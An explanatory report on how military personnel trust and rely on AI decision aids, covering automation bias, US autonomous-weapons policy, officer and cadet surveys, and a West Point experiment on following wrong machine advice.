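# How military personnel trust automated judgment, and what it shows about human oversight

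## What do trust and oversight mean in a military unit?

Armed forces have used machines that sort, steer and aim for about half a century. The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries track aircraft and missiles, and under defined conditions either can engage a target without a person firing each shot. Since 2017 the US programme Project Maven has used machine learning to find objects of interest in drone video. Machine-learning software learns its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which sets out this history in an April 2026 paper, considers the change from written rules to learned ones the real novelty, because engineers can trace why the older systems failed but often cannot do so with the newer ones.

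Many of the newer systems are decision aids (also called decision-support systems), software that classifies, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Governments tend to answer worries about military AI by pointing to that person. How well this answers the worry depends on whether the person could and would stop a wrong output. A wrong output can lead to friendly fire, an accidental attack on one's own or allied forces (also called fratricide in military reports). In 2003, for example, US Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Crews guard against friendly fire partly with identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder to help establish whether it is friendly.

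### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to perform as needed when something is at stake. A person relies on a system when they act on its output, whether or not they trust it. Trust and reliance are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, but in an organisation where people follow orders, one can easily occur without the other.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes a case in which people rely on a system without needing to trust it. On US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely, so the Navy instructs pilots in its flight manual to stay out of the loop and watch. Even a pilot who distrusts the computer keeps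 his hands off the stick. A person can also trust a system without relying on it. Suppose an intelligence analyst is confident that a program marks vehicles correctly in drone video, but her unit requires her to go through the footage by hand and report only what she has found herself.

The distinction matters for reading the evidence because researchers' measures of trust do not all capture the same thing. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) lists questionnaires, recordings of brain activity, analysis of facial expressions, and observation of whether people take the machine's advice. The last measures reliance, and would count every F/A-18 pilot on the catapult as trusting the automation, whether or not they do. Questionnaires have the opposite weakness, because respondents do not have to act on their answers. Questionnaire results can also conflict. In one survey of 18,000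 adults cited in the paper, 70 percent of respondents in China and 25 percent in the United States said they trusted AI, yet an earlier study of attitudes to robots found the American participants the most positive.

A general question about AI mostly measures dispositional trust, a person's standing readiness to trust machines, which varies with age, personality and culture. Konaev and colleagues distinguish this from situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, and learned trust, which comes from experience with a system. All three affect a crew's trust in the system it operates, so answers to a general question are a limited guide to that trust.

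More trust is not always better, because a system can be reliable in one situation and unreliable in another. Calibrated trust rises and falls with that reliability. ARI gives the example of an image-recognition model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would perform poorly on pictures of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. An analyst with calibrated trust would rely on the model over Houston and check it closely over Germany. This is hard because the model's outputs can be equally confident in both places, so the analyst may see no sign on the screen that its accuracy has dropped.

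### Two ways of misjudging a machine

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission, or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert, which they call an error of omission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates errors of commission with a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. 75 percent of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake. A pilot makes an error of omission when, for example, the autopilot lets the aircraft drift from its altitude without warning and the pilot does nothing, although the altimeter reading does not match the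 flight plan.

In both cases, evidence contradicting the machine was available. Jovchevski and colleagues make this part of the definition of the bias, so a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing available contradicts it has made an error but has not shown the bias. They distinguish a weak form, in which the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees the conflict and defers to the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as close to negligence. The two forms call for different remedies, because a prompt to check the altimeter may help a pilot who did not look at it but will do little for one who read it and decided the computer was right.

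They also exclude people who had no reasonable chance to check. If a unit gives a reviewer an impossible workload, or a few seconds for each decision, we can't infer anything about the reviewer's psychology from the approvals, and whoever set up the work is at fault. These cases are hard to distinguish in practice, because a reviewer may approve the same wrong target out of haste, inattention or deference, and a log of approvals doesn't record the reason.

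People also reject a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues review research that found this especially after people had seen a system make a mistake, even when it still outperformed them. A crew that has seen a false alarm may dismiss the next real one. So neither refusing nor approving a system's recommendation shows good judgment by itself.

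### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, an arrangement engineers also call supervisory control, the system acts unless a person stops it. An operator who freezes or looks away therefore blocks the action in the first arrangement but allows it in the second.

A weapon's hardware does not always determine how humans oversee it. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack, which puts a human in the loop. A change in procedure could remove that requirement without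 any change to the aircraft.

Operators also do not always approve the specific thing that the weapon finally hits. US policy lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the approval was based on a situation that no longer exists. The policy leaves open whether the drones may still hunt for the tanks one by one under that approval.

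### What the official rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department reissued it in January 2023, and its notice quoted an official who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

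US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. Anyone who proposed one had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The standard of judgment also does not require an operator to control a weapon continuously. Just Security interprets it as a duty on those who authorise and operate weapons to act within the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine.

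The "appropriate" amount of judgment has no agreed definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount depends on the weapon and its surroundings. This argument has some merit. A crew using a ship's gun to hit a missile seconds away can exercise judgment mainly before switching the gun on, while people planning a strike over two days can exercise it throughout. But an inspector has little to check if the standard changes with each case.

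Other governments use different terms. Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to UN experts in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain's Ministry of Defence uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in its wider doctrine, and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Control" suggests direct human operation of the weapon more strongly than "judgment" does, though Just Security finds it equally ambiguous. Agreement on a binding text looks distant. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that US and Russian resistance had put international rules in doubt.

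On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days, to update the US directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and on 23 September *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's senior review as the procedure in force. There may be an unpublished revision, but until one appears, the January 2023 text is the one to use.

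The memorandum hints at the direction. Its stated aims include faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. This is more concrete than "appropriate judgment", but it does not specify who must be able to correct the system, or how fast. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire involving systems that only recommend targets. A defence bill in Congress would write human judgment into law, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted in June that the bill did not describe what such judgment would look like.

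The loosest wording came from diplomacy. On 20 November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Under that wording, a person who presses "approve" a thousand times in a row would count as involved in every decision. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no written statement from the talks that included the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in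 charge of military AI*, described the agreement as covering only major military action and added that neither government had explained how it would work.

### A test of real oversight

Oversight is real if the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to stop a wrong output, and does stop some. The first four conditions test whether the reviewer could have stopped an error, and the fifth tests whether he or she would have. Oversight is nominal if the review satisfies the rule but would let nearly all wrong outputs through.

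Time is the easiest to put in a rule. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, arguing that anything less makes the operator a rubber stamp. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems, which leave people the least time. Five seconds may be enough to cancel an attack that already looks wrong, but it is too short to find out whether an attack is wrong.

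To check a machine's judgment, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine. If a screen shows only a symbol marked "hostile", a careful operator and a careless one will make the same decision. A second display helps only if it draws on a different source, since two screens fed by one faulty sensor will show the same error.

Skill with an automated system includes knowing how it fails as well as how to operate it. Konaev and colleagues describe a soldier driving in a partly unmanned truck convoy, who needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle. Experience does not guarantee this skill. A study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

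Formal authority can differ from authority in practice. A sergeant may have the power to refuse a target but know that every refusal brings a call from a superior. Whether he refuses depends heavily on operator culture, meaning the shared habits, training, incentives and expectations from which a crew learns when to question a machine or a superior. Sometimes a service has good reason to withhold authority. The Navy withholds it from pilots during a catapult launch because a pilot's correction is the greater danger, but it does not claim that the pilot is the safeguard during those seconds.

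The fifth part is evidence that reviewers stop wrong outputs, because a unit can meet the other four on paper and still approve every output. This evidence also goes out of date. Wood and Hamilton point out that forces have good reason to retrain their models on new battlefield data, and that small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to follow. Reviewers who learned to catch the old version's mistakes may miss the new one's.

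The override rate, the share of a machine's recommendations that people refuse, is not enough to show how well they catch its mistakes. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each go through them all. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B refuses one in ten at random, which on average means 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Reviewer C refuses 60 wrong ones and 40 right ones.

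| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs refused, of 100 (hit rate) | 0 (0.00) | 10 (0.10) | 60 (0.60) |
| Right outputs refused, of 900 (false-alarm rate) | 0 (0.00) | 90 (0.10) | 40 (0.04) |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0 | 0 | about 0.56 |
| Wrong outputs among those approved | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |

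B cannot tell a wrong output from a right one, but B and C have the same override rate, so a commander who saw only that figure would think them equally vigilant. The recommendations B lets through are wrong exactly as often as those the machine produced. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate distinguishes B from C. It is zero for B, as it is for anyone who refuses without regard to whether the output is wrong, including someone who refuses everything. For C it is 0.60 minus 0.044, or about 0.56.

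A low override rate does not prove the opposite, either. If the machine were wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a perfect reviewer would override it once. C scored much better than B but still approved 40 wrong recommendations and rejected 40 sound ones. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the unit was choosing buildings to bomb or missiles to shoot down.

The calculation also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and units at war seldom do. Investigators may eventually learn that an approved strike hit the wrong people, but when a reviewer refuses a target, often nobody checks whether the machine was right. In an exercise, the organisers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, but the reviewers may well know they are being tested.

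## What do service members say about trusting AI?

Researchers can ask service members about trust without knowing which of a machine's outputs were wrong. The answers describe an attitude, so they are better evidence of whether a reviewer would be inclined to doubt a machine than of whether the reviewer would overrule it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the most detailed survey. Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, ran it as an experiment in October 2023 with officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military will draw its future generals and admirals from these students, most of whom were between 36 and 55.

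### Rating an imaginary weapon

A conjoint experiment makes officers weigh things like accuracy, human control and civilian lives against each other. If a researcher asked about each one separately, most officers would presumably say it mattered. In the experiment, a computer generates each description by choosing its features at random, and the respondent gives it a single rating. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can compare the average ratings of high-accuracy and low-accuracy descriptions and attribute the difference to accuracy. Respondents also find it harder to work out which answer would make them look good.

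The officers in this experiment imagined a large war against an enemy of similar strength, in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine descriptions of the technology, each covering nine attributes, and rated their trust in it after each one from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so .50 is neutral.

| Attribute | What varied | Average trust (0 to 1) |
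|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air, space | No clear difference |
| Purpose | Strikes, intelligence collection, protection, communication relay | Intelligence .68, protection .66, strikes lower |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial, maximum | .59, .62, .70 |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed, full | Mixed .68, full .59, manual in between |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upwards | .47 at the highest level |
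| Friendly forces saved | From 0–2 upwards | .58 at the lowest level |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium, high | .67 at the highest level |
| Regulation | None, US, international | US .66, international .67, none lower |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel, Saudi Arabia | No clear difference |

These averages come from a small sample of nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's 2024 article on the survey for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He called it a convenience sample, meaning that he surveyed people he could reach, and said it did not represent the US military or even the Army and Navy. Because nine ratings from one officer reflect the same person's experience and temperament, the 800 ratings are much less informative than ratings from 800 different people would be. His statistical analysis accounts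 for this. The officers seem to have paid attention, since 87 percent of the paired answers agreed when Lushenko showed them the same scenario before and after the nine tasks.

Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised average trust only from .59 to .70, or from about 3.4 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale. Even a moderately precise system scored above neutral. Going from the lowest level of civilian casualties to the highest reduced trust by .31, nearly three times the effect of precision. Trust fell once a system caused more than 20 to 22 civilian deaths, regardless of what it contributed to the mission. One officer would accept civilian casualties only if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

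Officers trusted systems for intelligence collection about .07 more than systems for strikes, and systems for protection about .05 more, though the statistical evidence for the second difference is weaker. They also preferred "mixed-initiative" systems, in which a person keeps some control, to fully autonomous ones, and objected to full autonomy most when the purpose was a strike. "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision," one wrote. But they also trusted mixed-initiative systems more than manually operated ones, so they did not want as much human control as possible. The label did not specify how the person and the machine would share control. A system that gives its operator two seconds to object could count as mixed-initiative, even though the operator's oversight might be nominal.

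International regulation raised trust by about .09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko emphasises this result, but US regulation raised trust almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The safer reading is that officers wanted rules of some kind. Those who favoured congressional approval of military AI also tended to trust it more, and Lushenko suggests that political approval may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If that is the reason, some of the trust has little to do with how well the system works.

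The experiment offers some encouraging evidence on calibration, because officers reported more trust in systems described as more precise. But the officers read the system's precision in the description, along with how many civilians it had killed and how much it had helped the mission. A reviewer with a target on the screen knows none of this in advance. The experiment is good evidence that officers care about reliability, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a drop in it. Some ratings may not reflect reliability at all, since an officer who gives a low score to a system that has killed hundreds of civilians may simply be condemning the result.

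### From the battlefield to the war room

The 2026 paper draws conclusions about strategic-level decisions, in which leaders debate whether to use force and how to direct a war. But the officers rated technology used by Army forces in a war already under way, not a system built for those decisions. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko himself presented the same answers as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield.

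Lushenko argues that the findings apply beyond the survey's scenarios. He reasons that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level because they are responsible for turning tactical actions into strategic results. He suggests that scholars who disagree repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

His own research gives some reason to disagree. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes a separate experiment from the same month and the same two colleges. He randomly divided officers into five groups. Four groups read about AI that worked on tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. The fifth, the baseline group, read a version without these details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

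When AI helped with strategy under human oversight, officers trusted it 10.5 percent less than the baseline group did. Under machine oversight, trust was 18.8 percent lower and support 18.3 percent lower. But officers supported machine oversight of tactical decisions more than any other arrangement. This difference suggests that the conjoint results, in which officers rated battlefield equipment, may not show how they would treat a strategic adviser.

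### Supporting a machine one does not trust

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke call the combination of tactical decisions and machine oversight "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. The machine decides, and people carry out its orders. Lushenko reports that officers' support for this arrangement changed by around 6.5 percent from the baseline. They also supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

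He calls this gap a "trust paradox", in which people approve the use of a system they do not trust. Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao had already found the pattern in a survey experiment with the American public. In PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI*, George listed several beliefs that help explain it, including the fear of missing out, the hope that later versions will be more trustworthy, and the judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks.

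It can be rational to support using a system one doesn't trust. Trust concerns how well the system will perform, while support also depends on the alternatives. A commander might favour sending an unreliable robot into a minefield because the alternative is to send a soldier. Lushenko explains the officers' support in a similar way. He thinks they expect AI to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which senior leaders consider decisive against a strong enemy.

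*AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, discusses a less comfortable explanation. Lushenko says senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because the military's leadership keeps describing AI as game-changing. On this account, officers support AI partly because the institution expects them to. Two ratings on a five-point scale cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be true of the same person.

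The evidence is less clear on whether fear of falling behind rivals increases trust. In the five-group experiment, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow also trusted the technology more. In the conjoint experiment, however, officers' trust was much the same whether China, Russia or an ally also had the system. The conjoint result is better evidence about cause because Lushenko varied which other country had the system. In the five-group experiment, he only observed that the two opinions went together, and general enthusiasm for AI could produce both.

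Distrust could be a safeguard when a person must approve a machine's outputs, because a doubtful reviewer has a reason to check a second source or ask for more time. But the officers in the survey supported the technology despite distrusting it, and a reviewer may likewise set doubts aside when the unit wants the system used. This is an inference, since nobody in the survey had to approve a target. Still, a commander should not take a long run of approvals as a sign that the crew trusts the machine, or assume that a crew that complains about it would stop a bad strike.

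### Cadets and other armed forces

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than their future commanders did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, which misidentify more targets, especially if those systems contributed heavily to the mission. This is worrying if junior officers are expected to catch errors, because they may accept some wrong targets as necessary for success and see no reason to intervene.

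Comparing the cadets with the war-college officers cannot isolate the effect of age, because the groups also differ in rank, education and, above all, experience. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. In the podcast, Lushenko drew a more modest conclusion from their research, that training could bring cadets to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. Sparrow warned against deferring to "digital natives", people who have grown up with computers. Familiarity may have taught them that older people's fears were silly, or it may have made them stop noticing real dangers.

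Finnish officers were more cautious about handing over command, though increasingly keen to use the technology. Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. They received 134 replies, from 69 percent of the officers they invited. The questions assumed that the law permitted each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two grounds for objecting. Many respondents still wrote that AI should not make decisions for people, particularly about lethal force. Some thought a machine could give the order as well as a human if the situation left practically no choice, and one suggestion was that AI might command other machines but not soldiers.

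Officers in the Finnish survey were also asked whether they could rely directly on an AI-produced common operational picture, the shared display that shows a headquarters what is happening across the battlefield. Many said they could if the system had a proven record and they understood how it worked. Some expected the AI's picture to be better than one made by people, but wanted a person to interpret it. That person would need another source of information to catch most errors in the picture.

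Turunen and Keinonen summarise the answers as a demand for a human on the loop. Some comments, such as the view that humans should always have the last word, fit a human in the loop better. The respondents may not have had either arrangement firmly in mind, and a general wish for "human involvement" fits both.

By autumn 2025, the Finnish answers had shifted on whether to confine AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most respondents now wanted to use it as widely as possible because they thought limits would only give the adversary the advantage. Part of the change may reflect who took the course, but the shift is still a reason not to assume that American ratings from October 2023 describe opinion in late 2026.

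The Australian evidence comes from trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, analysed a 2019 survey of its officer cadets and midshipmen. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, also used survey data from the academy's cadets, whom they expect to be the first generation to deploy autonomous systems systematically. Turunen and Keinonen compared the Finnish, Australian and US findings and concluded that respondents in all three countries wanted people involved in decisions and trusted AI more when they understood how it worked. They caution that the questions and groups differed too much for a direct comparison.

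In the five-group experiment, however, Lushenko found that officers with more education trusted military AI less. This can fit with the earlier point about understanding, because people may come to trust a well-tested system as they learn how it works, while learning about AI in general may show them more ways it can fail.

Evidence from Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea bears less directly on trust in AI. Lushenko cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) as showing that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College weigh much the same factors as the Americans he studied. But their study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, is about using technology to enhance people's own abilities. An officer's view of enhancing soldiers may be a poor guide to whether she would believe a targeting program. Lushenko cites the Dutch work, by Verdiesen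 (2017), for the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, which he believes his own results contradict. The Korean study, by Lee and Zo (2017), examines how the military adopts group decision-support systems, so it concerns reliance more than trust.

### Measuring trust in a weapon

A single rating from 1 to 5 is a crude measure of trust, and the US Army has tried to build a better one. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Army laboratory in New Jersey developed questions intended for combat with the help of experienced soldiers at West Point. Existing trust questionnaires came mainly from research on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. Many of the new questions compared the machine with a "battle buddy", for instance in giving covering fire, guarding a flank or avoiding friendly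 fire.

The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live firing. The soldiers, mostly infantry, worked with armed drones and four-legged robots, and many filled in the questionnaire both before and after using them. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken. At another, a robot malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers could align its weapon and complete a round of practice. Such failures help a study of calibrated trust, because the soldiers' confidence ought to fall after them.

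The questionnaire did not yet work well. The team used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer in related ways. If a questionnaire measures trust, these groups should make sense as parts of trust. Three of the four groups did. One was about whether the device functions and follows the plan, another was about negligence and danger, and a third was about how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positively worded questions about trust, but they ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

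*The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* (Hadlington, Binder and colleagues, 2023) introduces a broader scale, which covers attitudes towards AI in defence generally, so it comes closer to measuring dispositional trust than trust in a particular weapon.

Service members may feel pressure to give an acceptable answer, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, and better wording would not remove it. Lushenko expects this bias to be strong in the military, where leaders set norms that subordinates follow. It could raise or lower reported trust, because officers may think that a modern commander should welcome AI or that a responsible one should insist on human control. Mixing nine attributes makes the expected answer harder to guess, but war-college students would still easily recognize that killing large numbers of civilians should lower the score.

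Most of the respondents were also students at the time, either cadets with no operational experience or officers between postings. As Lushenko acknowledges, they were not short of sleep or anxious, as they might be in a crisis. Because nearly all of them were officers or future officers, the surveys provide little evidence about the enlisted operators who work at many of the consoles.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines trust with reliance. The officers in his study only gave ratings, so his results cannot refute the claim that service members defer to machines. Testing that claim requires an experiment in which people have to act after receiving a machine's advice, such as the target-identification test that Samotin (2026) gave to 236 West Point cadets.

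## Do military users follow a machine's advice when it is wrong?

To test whether people give up a right answer because a machine disagrees, researchers have to know the right answer, record each person's answer before giving any advice, and then give wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports such a test, run in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education.

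### The West Point experiment

The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Three features distinguished the two: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The cadets practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five of these ten pictures hid the features only partly. The last five hid one feature completely, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

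After an average of eight in nine answers, the cadet received advice from a supposed team member and could then keep or change the answer. No AI took part. The survey software chose at random whether to call the adviser an algorithm or a human analyst, whether to say it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, however the adviser was described.

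The cadets were all taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample was not limited to engineers. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians who were 25 or younger, had attended university, and had done the same task in an earlier survey across nine countries.

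The study measured automation bias using only the five easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. This fits the definition of the bias, which requires contrary evidence to be available. But it leaves out the trials in which participants could not check the advice, which resemble the situations where an operator most needs help and is least able to catch a mistake.

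### What the percentages measure

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times out of 516, or 3.9 percent. Civilians did so 143 times out of 1,592, or 9.0 percent. About half the advice in these trials was right, so wrong advice misled people at about twice these rates.

A second pair of figures corrects for this. Kahn and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model, to compare cadets with civilians on 870 trials with wrong AI advice, holding constant age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. The model predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). Nearly all of the increase over the first pair comes from counting only the trials with wrong advice. Half of the cadets' 516 trials is 258, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8 percent. The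 same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0 percent.

Even the 8.3 percent figure understates how often cadets gave up a right answer, because it includes trials where they had already answered wrongly and the wrong advice agreed with them. In the practice rounds, cadets got 77 percent right and civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. If cadets did as well in the easier trials as in practice, they began about 200 of their 258 wrong-advice trials with a right answer and abandoned it about 10 percent of the time. On the same assumption, the figure for civilians would be around 35 percent, or closer to 25 percent if their accuracy rose to about 70 percent after practice.

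| Trials counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | about 10% | about 25–35% |

The bottom row comes closest to showing whether a reviewer would stop a wrong output, but a reviewer can also fail to stop one without showing any automation bias. On the same assumption, cadets began about 60 of the 258 trials with a wrong answer, which the wrong advice then confirmed. If we add the 20 switches, the machine's error would have gone uncorrected in about three trials out of ten, mostly because the cadet had independently made the same mistake. A unit that wants wrong outputs stopped therefore needs reviewers who are good at the task itself and willing to disagree.

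### Did people refuse good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. They conclude that people discounted correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. But these figures probably include many trials in which people agreed with the advice.

The paper counts a trial as aversion if the advice was right and the participant did not switch. By that definition, if a cadet correctly calls an aircraft friendly and keeps that answer after the AI agrees, the trial would count as aversion even though the cadet rejected no advice. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, which would exclude this cadet, but the number of trials does not fit that description.

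Each participant had five easier trials, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice. We would therefore expect about 524 easier trials with AI advice for the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9) and 1,560 for the civilians (702 × 5 × 4/9). The paper's totals are 516 and 1,592, so they seem to include all of these trials. Only about half of the trials should have had advice that contradicted the participant's answer, however skilled the participants were, because advice that is right at random half the time will disagree with any answer half the time.

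If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, the 229 trials counted as aversion are 89 percent of those 258. Judging by their practice scores, cadets would already have agreed with the advice in about 200 of the 258. That leaves perhaps 30 real refusals out of about 60 opportunities, though the true number of refusals could easily be 20 or 40. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of an algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

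They also infer, from the doubtful count, that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. The rough estimates are more encouraging. They suggest that cadets changed their answer in about half of the cases where correct advice contradicted them and only a tenth of the cases where wrong advice did.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Cadets were less willing than civilians to change their answers, whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues report overall switching rates of 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians. (The paper's summary tables give 14 and 23 percent, but by either measure cadets switched around 60 percent as often.) Cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time for an AI and 6.1 percent for a human analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the cadets' advantage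 in resisting bad advice may therefore come from a general reluctance to change their answers and have little to do with machines.

The description of the adviser's testing made more difference to the cadets. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when it said the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it said testing was still under way. For the civilians, the two rates were nearly identical. In the experiment, the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested source, but the cadets calibrated their trust to a description, as the officers in Lushenko's survey did. In service, this would protect them only if the description were honest and up to date.

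West Point teaches its students about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the result. The cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. But in the regression, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Attending West Point did, though the experiment can't show which aspect of West Point mattered.

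Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the result, because the researchers compared two existing groups without training either. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

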